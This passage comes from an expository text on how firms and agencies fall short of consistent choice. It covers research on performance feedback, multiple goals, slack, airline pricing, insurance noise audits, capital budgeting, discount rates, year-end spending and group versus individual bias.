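Responses to performance feedback also vary by country. Xue, Chen and Wu (2023), in *Performance feedback and firms' strategic actions*, pooled 101 studies from more than 18 countries and found much stronger effects in countries where managers have more discretion. This fits the view that the response comes from managers' own judgment, although these countries may also differ in how easily firms can borrow. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), a meta-analysis of 113 studies, likewise attributes much of the conflict in the evidence to differences in conditions and in the actions measured.

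### Two goals or more

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one goal, profitability, which researchers usually measure as return on assets. In *Structuring the situation*, Greve (2023) calls profitability a "master switch" because a shortfall in profit sets off changes across many activities. A firm that responds only to profitability satisfices, but it doesn't face the problem of conflicting, unranked goals that interested Cyert and March.

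Cyert and March thought that firms deal with such goals one at a time. To test this, a researcher needs to know what firms would do under other rules. Suppose a firm has goals for its profit and its size:

| Profit | Size | Rule 1: profit first, then size | Rule 2: each goal separately | Rule 3: take comfort in the better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Too small | Works on profit | Works on both | Works on both |
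| Too low | Satisfactory | Works on profit | Works on profit | Changes little |
| Satisfactory | Too small | Works on size | Works on size | Changes little |
| Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Changes little | Changes little | Changes little |

Only firms that miss both goals can distinguish the first rule from the second, and a sample may contain few of them.

Greve (2008), in *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, proposed that managers compare their firm's size with that of other firms and try to catch up. Using data on insurance companies, he found that those below their aspiration level for size grew faster, and that this effect was stronger when their profits were satisfactory. This supports sequential attention, with managers attending to profit before size. But insurers need capital to back new policies, so the pattern may also arise because unprofitable insurers want to grow but can't.

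The result also supports only a weak version of Cyert and March's idea. A firm that always puts profit before size has no reason to switch back and forth as the company with plans P and S did.

Other studies fit the second rule better. "Safe or Profitable?" (Vibha Gaba and Greve, 2019) examines airlines, whose safety and profit goals can conflict because replacing ageing aircraft early improves safety but costs money. In his 2023 article, Greve lists this among the studies in which firms treat their goals separately. He also cites evidence that firms change their market position when their market share is low and improve safety after accidents. A firm that left each goal to a different department would respond in much the same way.

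Sequential attention is hard to define when a firm has three goals. A firm that has met one of two goals turns to the other, but a firm that has met one of three must choose between the remaining two, and Cyert and March gave no rule for choosing. *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals* (Hu, 2012) examined fuel efficiency, safety and reliability in the American car industry from 1980 to 2009. These goals affect one another. For example, a lighter car uses less fuel but may protect its passengers less well.

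Hu's main method, panel vector autoregression, predicts the result on each goal from earlier results on all three, so the researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand which goal influences which. Attention shifted among the goals in complicated ways that depended on the context and on how the goals were correlated, and Hu concluded that the theory needs substantial modification. Earlier researchers had assumed that all firms in an industry follow the same rule, which may be part of the problem. If half the car makers turn from fuel efficiency to safety and the other half to reliability, the average will describe neither group.

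Firms sometimes shift attention openly. After Toyota recalled cars for safety reasons, its project general manager for vehicle safety told *Automotive News* in 2010 that the company was moving engineers to safety work, which might slow some product development. The recall was a relevant change in circumstances, so the shift was not a preference reversal.

One goal can also be a means to another. Researchers who followed 2,477 Spanish manufacturers treated productivity as an intermediate goal that serves profitability, and they distinguished two rules for allocating attention. Under a priority rule, managers attend to the more important goal first. Under a causality rule, they use the lower goal to diagnose problems with the higher one. For example, if a bakery's profit is low but each worker bakes plenty of loaves, managers can look at prices rather than the ovens. The researchers measured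 how much each firm's capital investment varied and found evidence of both rules.

*Goal Hierarchies* (2026) develops the same point. Firms see results on sub-goals before results on the primary goal, and their responses to one depend on the other. The paper concludes that firms handle several goals with more sophistication than earlier research suggested.

These findings fit poorly with Cyert and March's theory. A firm that uses productivity to help explain its profits behaves much like the textbook unitary decision-maker, with one objective and several instruments. However, the goals studied serve a common end, so the findings don't show that a firm would handle conflicting demands from its union and its bank with the same sophistication.

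### When the results disagree

The third rule in the table applies to inconsistent performance feedback, when a firm does well by one standard and badly by another. Managers can then choose which result to focus on. Hu describes a 2007 study by Audia and Brion, who found that people with one good result and one bad one tend to concentrate on the good one, and so change too little.

Keil, Syrigos and colleagues, in *(In)consistent performance feedback and the locus of search*, looked for this in records of pharmaceutical firms around the world. When a firm missed its primary goal, it searched more in unfamiliar technologies and outside the company. It did less of this distant search when it missed the primary goal but did well on a secondary one. Keil and colleagues attribute the difference to managers who want to think well of themselves. But the good result may also have been real evidence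 about the firm's prospects. If a firm's profit is down but another measure of its health is strong, its managers have some reason to expect a recovery without moving into a new field.

A firm can also get conflicting feedback on a single goal. Suppose its return on assets falls from 12 per cent to 10 per cent while its rivals earn 7 per cent. It has done badly compared with its own past and well compared with its peers. *Strategic responses to performance below aspiration* (2025) examined 5,747 firm-years of data on 967 Chinese firms from 2008 to 2019. Firms that fell short of their own past performance changed their strategy less, while firms that fell short of their peers changed it more. Cyert and March's formula combines the two comparisons into one number, so a researcher who uses it could find no effect because the two opposite effects cancel out.

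The goal a firm pursues first may affect its later results. Eling, Jia and Schaper studied insurers, for whom growth, profitability and safety can conflict, and found that firms that initially put profitability before growth were more likely to reach "profitable growth". The order may have helped them, or the insurers with the best business may have been the ones that could make a profit early.

### Measured slack

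Most studies of slack use ratios from company accounts. Current assets divided by current liabilities shows how much a firm could spend soon. A firm with £30 million in current assets and £20 million to pay within a year has a ratio of 1.5. Overheads as a share of sales suggest how much slack the firm has absorbed in staff and offices. Low debt relative to owners' capital suggests that the firm could borrow more.

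None of these ratios measures slack as Cyert and March defined it, because the accounts don't show the minimum needed to keep everyone in the coalition. A ratio of 1.5 may be more than enough for a consulting firm but barely enough for a toy shop buying its Christmas stock.

Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati used a measure closer to the definition of slack in "Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?" (1996). They surveyed managers of more than 250 departments in two multinational companies and asked how badly output would suffer if the department lost a tenth of its staff time or its budget. They counted a department as having a lot of slack if its manager expected little harm. Managers may hide slack from researchers, as they do from head office.

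Nohria and Gulati found that departments with moderate slack innovated more than those with very little or a great deal, a pattern called an inverted U. They reasoned that people with no slack have no time to experiment, while people with too much don't stop poor projects. Researchers test for such a curve by adding a squared term to the equation. For example, if innovation equals 6S − S², where S is slack, it rises until S is 3 and then falls.

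A meta-analysis of dozens of studies by Francis Daniel, Franz Lohrke and colleagues (2004) found that firms with more slack tended to perform better financially. The causation could easily run the other way, since profitable firms accumulate cash. *Swinging a double edged sword* (2010), which used a large dataset covering six years, reports that slack increased growth directly but also reduced it indirectly, by reducing entrepreneurial management, roughly the habit of pursuing opportunities before one has the resources for them.

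These studies measured innovation, growth and profit but not conflict, so they do not test Cyert and March's claim that slack helps people with incompatible demands stay together. The claim is plausible, because a firm with money to spare can meet more of those demands. But people can also argue over who gets the spare money. A test would need a count of disputes, such as formal grievances or appeals against budgets, in firms whose income rose or fell for reasons outside their control.

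### Attention in annual accounts

Sequential attention is a claim about what managers think about and when, but company accounts usually appear only once a year or once a quarter. If a firm's executives worry about profit in spring and market share in autumn, the annual figures will look as if they attended to both at once. The accounts can also mislead in the opposite direction, because managers who watch all their goals all the time may still act on only one a year if a new factory and a new product line together would cost too much.

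It is also unclear whose attention the records reflect. Greve (2023) calls the total evidence on profit and satisficing impressive, but points out that the chief executive or top team may start the search, people elsewhere in the firm work out the details, and the top team or the board approves the result. There is little evidence that individual employees satisfice on the goals their organizations give them. If head office demands a recovery plan from every division that misses its budget, managers will produce one after each shortfall, whether or not they think anything is wrong.

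Managers may also know more about performance than the number researchers use can show. A research director who misses a patent target may first look at things nobody counts, such as whether the laboratory's best chemists are about to leave. Greve thinks this wider look can direct the search that follows in ways current theory doesn't capture. If the director then raised the chemists' pay, the raise would look in the records like a response to the missed patent target.

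## Inconsistent choices measured inside firms and agencies

A few organizations have let researchers see the forecasts, price quotes and budgets behind their decisions. These records can show inconsistency more directly than company accounts because they often contain two answers to the same question.

### How an airline sets a fare

*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) uses two years of fares, bookings and demand forecasts provided by a large, unnamed American airline, along with the code of its pricing program. The sample covers nearly 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes.

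Three departments supply the program with what it needs:

| Department | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Network planning | Which routes to fly, how often, and with how many seats |
| Pricing | The menu of possible fares and their restrictions, such as buying 14 days ahead |
| Revenue management | Forecasts of how many people would buy at each fare |

The program then sets how many seats to sell at each fare on the menu. Even on the smallest flights in the sample, the seats can be divided among the fares in over 1.5 million ways. Choosing the menu at the same time would give more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, too many to search for the best combination. The program instead uses a shortcut based on a rule that Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published in 1972.

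Littlewood's rule is to hold a seat back for a later customer if the high fare, multiplied by the chance of selling the seat at that fare, comes to more than the low fare on offer today. Suppose the low fare is $100 and the high fare is $300:

| Seat held back | Chance of a $300 sale, honest forecast | Average income | Chance of a $300 sale, inflated forecast | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
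| First | 90% | $270 | 95% | $285 |
| Second | 70% | $210 | 85% | $255 |
| Third | 45% | $135 | 65% | $195 |
| Fourth | 25% | $75 | 40% | $120 |
| Fifth | 10% | $30 | 20% | $60 |

With the honest forecast, the program holds back three seats, because a fourth would bring in $75 on average and the airline can sell it now for $100. With the inflated forecast, it holds back four. An analyst who wants higher fares can therefore get them by exaggerating demand.

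The airline's program, whose code has hardly changed in 25 years, has several known faults. It prices each flight as if the airline had no other flights and no competitors. It also treats all the days until departure as a single future period, although the airline recalculates its fares every day. According to Hortaçsu and colleagues, these simplifications tend to make the program undervalue an unsold seat and so charge too little.

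### Fares too low, forecasts too high

Demand is inelastic at a given price if raising that price would bring in more money, because few customers would leave. Suppose a half-empty flight would sell 20 seats at $60, for $1,200, or 16 seats at $90, for $1,440. An airline that wants profit should never charge $60 on that flight. But when a plane has plenty of room, the program offers the lowest fare on the menu, even if $90 is also available.

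Hortaçsu and colleagues checked the pricing department's menus against the revenue management department's demand estimates. By those estimates, demand was inelastic at the lowest fare on the menu in 98 per cent of the sample, which implies that the fare was too low. Natan explained in a university press release, reprinted in Disabled World's *How Airline Ticket Pricing Really Works, Study Finds* (2023), that the pricing team chooses its menu without using the airline's internal demand predictions.

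The revenue management analysts know that fares come out too low. They have no authority over the fare menu, but they control the forecasts, so they inflate them. On average they predicted 15 per cent more bookings than the airline got, and the excess shrank from nearly 25 per cent early on to 8 per cent close to departure. As a result, the program holds back more seats and offers the lowest fare less often. Fares were in the inelastic range on 38 per cent of flights, compared with 98 per cent if the program had always offered the lowest fare.

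The sales manager in the earlier heater example also inflated her forecasts, but she did it to protect her commission. Hortaçsu and colleagues found nothing in the airline's performance measures to suggest that its departments wanted different things. The analysts exaggerate to raise the whole airline's profit, which is also what the pricing department wants.

Hortaçsu and colleagues tested whether either department could do better on its own. They estimated true demand from the airline's bookings and website searches on 39 routes where no other airline flew nonstop, then simulated what would happen if only one department changed its input.

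Hortaçsu and colleagues first had the pricing department remove every fare that the revenue management figures showed to be too low. Revenue fell by 5 per cent, because the department had matched its menu to biased figures. They then left the menus alone and scaled the forecasts up or down. Smaller forecasts reduced revenue, while larger ones raised it by less than 1 per cent, and only if the analysts exaggerated by over 50 per cent more than they already did. They conclude that the biased inputs are best responses to each other, given the program that combines them.

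"Best response" slightly overstates the result, since the forecasts could have been a little more profitable. The simulations also tried only one of an enormous number of possible menu changes. An earlier abstract of *Organizational Structure and Pricing* reported almost the opposite, that the teams did not allow optimally for each other's biases. But in each version, one department can achieve little by itself. Another early abstract adds that coordinating all the inputs would raise fares and revenue. The airline is much like the furniture maker that earned 5 but could have earned 8 if both of its departments had changed at once.

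### What a single decision-maker would charge

Hortaçsu and colleagues also simulated a unitary decision-maker, who knows the true demand, allows for the airline's other flights and plans for fares changing again tomorrow. The calculation is so demanding that they could run it only for routes with one or two flights a day. This table compares the result with the pricing department's failed attempt to act alone. Present practice is set to 100 in each case, and travellers' surplus is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid.

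| | Present practice | Pricing department removes low fares | One decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 95.1 | 114.3 |
| Seats sold | 100 | 76.5 | 97.8 |
| Leisure travellers' surplus | 100 | 59.8 | 108.1 |
| Business travellers' surplus | 100 | 98.7 | 76.7 |
| Total welfare | 100 | 95.1 | 94.3 |

The single decision-maker would charge lower fares than the airline does early on, when leisure travellers book, and higher fares just before departure, when business travellers book. It would earn 14 per cent more revenue. Total welfare would be lower, because business travellers, who currently benefit from the airline's poor coordination, would lose more than everyone else gained.

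The airline may not be trying to maximize revenue from each flight. Natan herself suggested that it might want to build customer loyalty or avoid attention from regulators. Such a goal could explain low fares, but it doesn't explain why one department files them and another works to keep passengers from seeing them. The evidence of miscoordination comes from the airline's own figures, so unlike the 14 per cent, it doesn't depend on what the economists assume about the airline's goal.

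The study also tests Friedman's argument that economists can treat firms as if they maximized profit. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated demand a second time, assuming that the airline had chosen its fares optimally. Their first estimate implied that a 1 per cent rise in fares would lose the airline about 1 per cent of its passengers. The second implied a loss of about 4 per cent, because the airline's low fares would be optimal only if travellers were very price-sensitive. An economist who assumed a unitary firm would therefore have greatly overestimated how sensitive customers were to price.

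A different objection is that consistency costs money. The airline would need new software, better demand estimates and a reorganization to capture that 14 per cent. It also has to file its fares in systems it shares with other airlines and travel agents. Hortaçsu and colleagues treat the gap as a lower bound on what these obstacles cost. This reading is right if the airline has weighed the change and sensibly decided against it, but an organization whose departments don't coordinate on fares may not have weighed it.

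Competition hasn't removed the problem either. Forecasts were slightly more inflated, and inelastic fares more common, on routes where the airline had nonstop competitors. An airline can't lose customers to a better-coordinated rival if every rival is organized the same way, and job advertisements show that all the major American airlines divide pricing between the same two departments, as do hotels, cruise lines and car rental firms.

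### Two underwriters and one policy

Two people in the same job at an insurance company can give different answers to the same customer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this unwanted variation between judgments of the same case "noise". He told The Conversation that nobody can identify noise in a single judgment. Since normally only one employee handles each case, a company often doesn't know how much noise it has.

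A noise audit gives many employees the same cases and compares their answers. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), a review of the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports the results of one that Kahneman and a colleague ran at an insurance company. Underwriters, who price policies, differed by a median of 55 per cent on identical policies. Claims adjusters, who decide what to pay out, differed by 43 per cent on identical claims. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives from various industries how much they would expect experts to differ, the median answer was 10 per cent.

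If two underwriters' quotes average £10,000, a 55 per cent difference means that one might ask for £7,250 and the other for £12,750. With a 10 per cent difference, the quotes would be £9,500 and £10,500. The result doesn't seem peculiar to one insurer. *The Noisy Business of the Law and Insurance Claims*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes a test with 50 underwriters and a second at another insurance company, where the difference was closer to 60 per cent.

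The errors don't cancel out over thousands of policies, because customers choose which quotes to accept. Suppose a policy costs the insurer £10,000 on average, its underwriters quote either £7,500 or £12,500 with equal chance, and a competitor always quotes £10,000. The average quote is right, but the insurer sells only the policies it has underpriced and loses £2,500 on each one. According to the book, one senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An audit can't check that guess, because it measures how much the quotes disagree, not which of them is right.

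*Noise* distinguishes several kinds of variation, and they matter differently for coherent choice. Suppose Anna and Ben both quote for a bakery and a garage:

| | Bakery | Garage |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Ben, if he is stricter in general | £10,000 | £12,000 |
| Ben, if he worries about different things | £12,000 | £9,000 |

If Ben is simply stricter, he and Anna still agree that the garage is the worse risk, and the book calls the difference level noise. If Ben worries about fire in bakeries and Anna about theft from garages, the difference is pattern noise, and the insurer's ranking of its customers depends on who handles the file. That is a preference reversal for the company, though Anna and Ben may each be consistent. According to Arnold Kling's review for Econlib, Kahneman and his co-authors think pattern noise is the largest source of noise in many systems. The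 third kind, occasion noise, appears when the same person judges the same case differently at different times, as some fingerprint examiners did when they saw the same prints again weeks later.

Public bodies also make inconsistent decisions. In a 1977 survey of 47 judges, which Kling also cites, recommended sentences for the same burglary ranged from 30 days to five years in prison. The US Congress passed a law in 1984 that led to mandatory sentencing ranges, and variation fell significantly. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory, and according to strategy+business the disparity between sentences then doubled.

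Such rules have drawbacks. Kling points out that *Noise* recommends both choosing people with excellent judgment and restricting them with tighter guidelines, which may put those people off. A rule that charged every bakery £10,000 would eliminate noise but ignore the difference between a careful bakery and a careless one. Averaging several independent quotes is an alternative that keeps people's judgment, but it is expensive. Averaging four underwriters' quotes halves the typical random error but takes four times as many underwriters.

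Competitors should drive out an insurer that keeps underpricing its policies, unless most insurers are noisy. In that case, they can all add a margin to their quotes to cover the mistakes, and none of them loses business to a more consistent rival. The executives' answer of 10 per cent also suggests that many companies don't know they have anything to fix.

### Budgets and the organization chart

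Companies with several divisions tend to move money from those doing well to those doing poorly. Economists had mostly explained this by conflicts between head office and the divisions. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, proposed the simpler explanation that people dividing a budget drift toward equal shares. If so, the allocation depends on how many divisions share the budget.

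Suppose a company has £120 million to invest. On the merits, its drug business deserves £70 million, its chemicals £30 million and its paints £20 million. Head office settles halfway between these amounts and equal shares. Then somebody reorganizes the drug business into two divisions, one for human medicines and one for animal medicines, without changing anything it makes:

| | On the merits | Three divisions | Four divisions |
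|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | £70m | £55m | £65m |
| Chemicals | £30m | £35m | £30m |
| Paints | £20m | £30m | £25m |

The drug business gets £10 million more because the organization chart now shows it as two units. A firm that did this would violate the rule that a decision should not depend on how the options are described.

Companies have other reasons to spread money across divisions. Dai, Giroud and colleagues (2024), in *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, model a firm that finds it costly to raise money from outside. Such a firm should consider each division's risk as well as its productivity, so it is sometimes right not to give the most money to the most productive division. Brusco and Panunzi, in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, point out that managers like controlling money and may work less hard if head office takes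 it away whenever another division looks better. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* similarly notes that taking resources from a division may be costly enough to constrain top managers.

Brusco and Panunzi's argument could account for part of the effect in the table. Splitting the drug business creates a second manager whom head office needs to keep motivated, so the split is a relevant change. It is hard to separate that motive from a simple habit of sharing equally using company records alone, so Bardolet and colleagues also ran experiments in which managers divided a budget with no real division heads to placate. These show the habit in individuals, but it is harder to tell whether it persists in a real budget round, with its committees and appeals.

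An odd allocation can still be consistent. In *Conglomerate Investment, Skewness, and the CEO Long-Shot Bias*, Schneider and Spalt (2016) found that companies with several divisions invest more than comparable single-business firms in divisions that have a small chance of a very large gain. They interpret this as a mistake because the stock market values such companies at a discount. But a chief executive who always overpays for long shots is choosing consistently.

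### One rate for unlike projects

When a company considers an investment, it compares the expected return with a required return, called the discount rate or hurdle rate. Textbooks recommend a higher rate for riskier projects. The usual formula starts with the return on a safe government bond and adds a premium multiplied by beta, which measures how strongly an investment's value moves with the stock market. If the bond pays 3 per cent and the premium is 5 per cent, the required return is 6 per cent for a project with a beta of 0.6 and 14 per cent for a project with a beta of 2.2.

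Many firms use the same discount rate for all their projects. Suppose a company owns a water utility with a beta of 0.6 and a drug laboratory of equal value with a beta of 2.2. Its overall beta is 1.4, which gives a company-wide rate of 10 per cent.

| Project | Expected return | Rate for its own risk | Company's rate | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water main | 8% | 6% | 10% | Rejects a good project |
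| Drug trial | 12% | 14% | 10% | Accepts a bad one |

If the company sold the laboratory, its rate would fall to 6 per cent and it would approve the water main it had just rejected, though nothing about the water main had changed.

*The WACC Fallacy* looked for this mistake in company investment. (WACC, the weighted average cost of capital, is what a firm pays its lenders and shareholders for their money.) Managers use betas, which measure market risk, but fail to adjust them from project to project. Companies invested more in a side business when it was riskier than their main one, as they would if they used the main business's rate for both. The same mistake can lead a company to pay too much when it buys a riskier one. From share prices, the study estimates the loss at about 8 per cent of the deal's value, or $16 million per takeover.

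Retail chains make a similar simplification. *Coarse Wage-Setting and Behavioral Firms* (2022) describes a 2019 study by DellaVigna and Gentzkow, *Uniform pricing in US retail chains*, which found that chains charged uniform prices in stores with very different customers. These chains, like the company with one discount rate, treat different cases alike, unlike the noisy insurer, which gives different answers to identical cases. One advantage of a single discount rate is that it removes each division's reason to lobby head office by arguing that its own projects are safe.

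### Rates that lag behind

A company's discount rate should also follow its cost of capital as interest rates and share prices change. Gormsen and Huber (2025) tested this in *Corporate Discount Rates*. Managers of listed companies sometimes mention both figures on their regular conference calls with investors and analysts. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at about 9 to 9.5 per cent and its discount rate at 15 per cent. Research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from calls between 2002 and 2021, which gave Gormsen and Huber data on about 2,500 large firms in 20 countries.

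Managers' estimates of their cost of capital moved with the financial markets, but their discount rates mostly stayed the same. Over periods of less than two years, a change in the cost of capital had no effect on the discount rate on average. Over three or four years, a rise of 1 percentage point in the cost of capital went with a rise of only 0.25 points in the discount rate, and two-thirds of firms had not changed their rate. The two moved roughly together only over periods of more than ten years. In the United States, the gap between them widened by about 2.5 points between 2002 and 2021 as the cost of capital fell.

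Suppose a firm's cost of capital is 9 per cent and its discount rate is 12 per cent. It approves a project that returns 12 per cent, 3 points above its cost of capital. Some years later its cost of capital has fallen to 7 per cent, but its discount rate is still 12 per cent, so it rejects a project that returns 11 per cent, 4 points above its cost of capital. The rejected project was the more profitable of the two after the cost of capital. Firms with a gap between discount rate and cost of capital that was one percentage point wider had investment rates 0.8 points lower the following year.

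A high discount rate may not be a mistake, because many firms leave head-office overheads out of a project's costs and raise the rate to compensate. Among firms that include all overheads, the gap between the discount rate and the cost of capital is much smaller, though it doesn't disappear. Leaving out overheads affects the level of discount rates more than their failure to move with the cost of capital, and Gormsen and Huber checked that differences in overheads did not drive their results.

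On the calls, many managers also argued that a stable rate protects investors because it keeps executives from expanding the company for the sake of growth whenever money is cheap. On this view, a rate that ignores the market is a commitment, like the rule against reopening budgets mid-year. But these managers had chosen the rate themselves and were speaking to their own investors, so they had reason to defend it.

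The evidence on competition is clearer here than in the airline study. Firms with little market power have not substantially widened their gap since 2002, while firms with more market power have kept their rates stable and let the gap grow. Gormsen and Huber reason that a firm facing strong competitors can't keep earning much more than its cost of capital, so insisting on a high return hurts it. Competition seems to discipline firms when a rival can profit from a firm's mistake by building the factory it refused to build, but no rival was organized to take advantage of the airline's mistakes.

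### Money that expires

Many government agencies lose whatever they haven't spent by the end of the financial year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney used American federal purchasing records to show that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week during the rest of it. Information technology projects bought at the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings than those bought earlier.

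The surge begins sensibly, with agencies holding some money back because they can't be sure what they will need. Suppose that in May a manager declines to spend $1 million on new printers that would be worth $600,000 to her agency, because a summer emergency might need the money more. No emergency comes, and in the last week of September she can either buy the printers or lose the $1 million, so she buys them. Her choices are consistent, because the money was worth less to her agency in September than in May. But a dollar was worth the same to the government as a whole in both months, since the Treasury could have kept it. The government rejected the printers and then bought them only because of its own rule that agencies lose unspent money.

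The timing alone doesn't prove waste, since some work naturally falls at the end of the year and contracts that take months to negotiate may be ready only then. The lower ratings are better evidence of waste, although projects signed in a rush may differ from others in unrecorded ways. Liebman and Mahoney also looked at the Department of Justice, which can keep some of its unspent money for later technology projects. Its year-end surge in technology spending was much smaller. One department is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that expiring budgets cause the surge.

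Letting agencies keep unspent money also has drawbacks. A legislature that sees large savings may cut the next budget, and an agency that can save indefinitely is harder to supervise. The expiry rule keeps legislators in control of public money but leads to some bad purchases in September.

### Asking an organization twice

Psychologists have often tested individuals for preference reversals by wording the same choice in different ways. *Coarse Wage-Setting and Behavioral Firms* notes that research on the biases of firms is scarce compared with research on individuals, partly because the same experiments can't easily be run on firms. The evidence here on how wording and grouping change a choice comes from individual managers, such as those in the budget experiments of Bardolet and colleagues, so it doesn't show a preference reversal in an organization itself.

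The noise audits come closer, since the underwriters were giving the answers that their company would have given. But the quotes in an audit don't go to customers, and in practice a supervisor might have caught some of the worst ones. The nearest thing to a real test is an accident described in *Noise*, an article for managers by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues. A longtime customer of a financial services firm mistakenly submitted the same application to two of its offices. The employees were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but the two offices sent back very different quotes, and the customer took the business to a competitor.

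Researchers could deliberately send an insurer or a bank pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and the order of the facts, with some pairs going to one office and others split between two. The replies would be the organization's own decisions, made after whatever checks it applies. Differences between offices would show how much the decision depends on who makes it, and differences within an office would show how much it depends on the wording or the day. This would be harder to do with large investments, because a board that receives the same proposal twice in a year will usually remember it.

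## Experiments comparing groups with individuals

A company that doesn't trust one underwriter's quote can ask several underwriters to decide together. Their random errors then partly cancel, but errors that most people share do not, and a group may make those errors more often than its members would alone. Psychologists and economists have tested how groups and individuals differ by giving both the same problems.

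Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found fewer than 30 studies comparing groups with individuals. The studies covered 15 kinds of error, seven of which had only one study each. One experiment found groups more sensitive than individuals to how a choice was worded, and another found them less so. Results were also mixed on preference reversals, in which people's preferences change with how they are asked. Groups reversed their preferences more often than individuals when asked to choose and to rank, but less often when asked to choose and to match, which means adjusting one option until it is as good as the other.

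Kerr and colleagues concluded that whether groups or individuals are more biased depends on the kind of error, how common it is among individuals, the size of the group and, above all, how the group turns its members' opinions into a decision.

### From opinions to a decision

Majority voting makes an error less common if fewer than half of individuals make it, and more common if more than half do. Suppose that 30 per cent of people get a problem wrong, and five people picked at random settle it by majority vote. The group errs if at least three of them do. The chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2 per cent. Four errors add 2.8 per cent and five add 0.2, so the group errs 16 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent of people get the problem wrong, the group errs 84 per cent of the time.

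Other ways of deciding give very different results for the same five people:

| How the group decides | Group errs if 30% of people do | Group errs if 70% of people do |
|---|---|---|
| The majority wins | 16% | 84% |
| Every opinion with a supporter is equally likely to win | 42% | 58% |
| One correct member convinces the rest | 0.2% | 17% |
| One mistaken member convinces the rest | 83% | 99.8% |

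These effects are stronger in larger groups. A majority of eleven people errs 8 per cent of the time in the first case and 92 per cent in the second. Kerr and colleagues give the everyday example of the 1992 American presidential election, in which Clinton led Bush by 6 points among voters and by 37 points in the electoral college.

According to Kerr and colleagues, something close to majority rule describes groups best on matters of judgment, where nobody can prove an answer right. On simple mathematical problems, one member with the solution can usually convince the others. However, a bad argument may also convince people. Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins (1990) studied the conjunction error, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, such as thinking a rival is more likely to cut its prices and gain customers than to gain customers. Groups of four in which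 three members had avoided the error beforehand still made it 58 per cent of the time.

Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002), in *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, also found that majority rule combined people's information well on some problems but did not reduce their bias on the hardest ones. This is to be expected if most people get the hardest problems wrong, because the majority will then usually be wrong too.

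Majority voting can make an organization more consistent without making it more accurate. If 30 per cent of a company's managers would wrongly reject an application, two managers picked at random will disagree about it 42 per cent of the time, and two committees of five will disagree 27 per cent of the time. The figures are the same if 70 per cent would wrongly reject it, but then the committees mostly agree on the wrong answer.

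Voting can also enlarge or shrink the effect of wording. Suppose 55 per cent of directors would approve a proposal worded one way and 45 per cent would approve it worded another way. Boards of five deciding by majority vote would approve it 59.3 and 40.7 per cent of the time, so the gap grows from 10 points to 18.6. If the proposal is poor, and only 15 and 5 per cent of directors would approve it, boards would approve it 2.7 and 0.1 per cent of the time, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to less than 3.

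Kerr and colleagues used this point to reinterpret a 1978 experiment by Kaplan and Miller, in which mock jurors judged a defendant guiltier when his lawyer was obnoxious than when the prosecutor was. The difference disappeared after juries of twelve discussed the case for ten minutes. Kaplan thought discussion had drawn the jurors' attention back to the evidence. But the evidence was either strong or weak, so most jurors already leaned the same way, and majority rule alone would have removed the difference.

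### Groups and expected utility

Expected utility theory is economists' standard for consistent choice under risk. A person who follows it gives each outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. If she prefers £30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £40, she should also prefer a 25 per cent chance of £30 to a 20 per cent chance of £40, because each option in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of getting the matching option in the first.

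Many people take the certain £30 in the first choice and the chance of £40 in the second, a pattern called the common-ratio inconsistency. If someone drew lots to see who would face the first choice, a person with these preferences might plan to gamble and then change her mind once picked. But expected utility is a stricter standard than ranking all options without cycles, and someone who likes certainty may not think she has made a mistake.

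Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, required pairs of people to agree on choices of this kind. The pairs showed much the same pattern of inconsistency as individuals. With one exception, taking part in a pair did not make people more consistent when they chose alone.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, found that groups of three could be worse than individuals. They had 156 students in Rotterdam make choices alone, then in threes, then alone again. Some threes decided by majority and others had to be unanimous, while a control group decided alone throughout. The share of answers showing the common-ratio inconsistency changed as follows:

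| | First stage, all alone | Second stage, some in threes |
|---|---|---|
| Always alone | 39% | 39% |
| Majority rule | 39% | 56% |
| Unanimity | 45% | 59% |

Baillon and colleagues simulated groups by counting the choices people had made alone as votes. These groups were about as inconsistent as the real ones, so discussion was not the main cause of the inconsistency.

Voting can do this even if most members are consistent. Suppose Dana takes the safer option in both choices, Erik takes the riskier option in both, and Fay takes the safer one first and the riskier one second. Dana and Fay outvote Erik in the first choice, and Erik and Fay outvote Dana in the second. The group ends up with Fay's answers, although she is its only inconsistent member. Baillon and colleagues calculated that if 30 per cent of people always choose the safer option, 30 per cent always choose the riskier one, and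 40 per cent choose like Fay, then 57 per cent of three-person groups deciding by majority vote will be inconsistent. With a different mix of people, voting can make groups more consistent than their members.

### When one option is plainly better

A gamble that offers a better chance of the same prize is better whatever a person's attitude to risk. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. More generally, one gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every sum and a better chance of reaching at least one sum.

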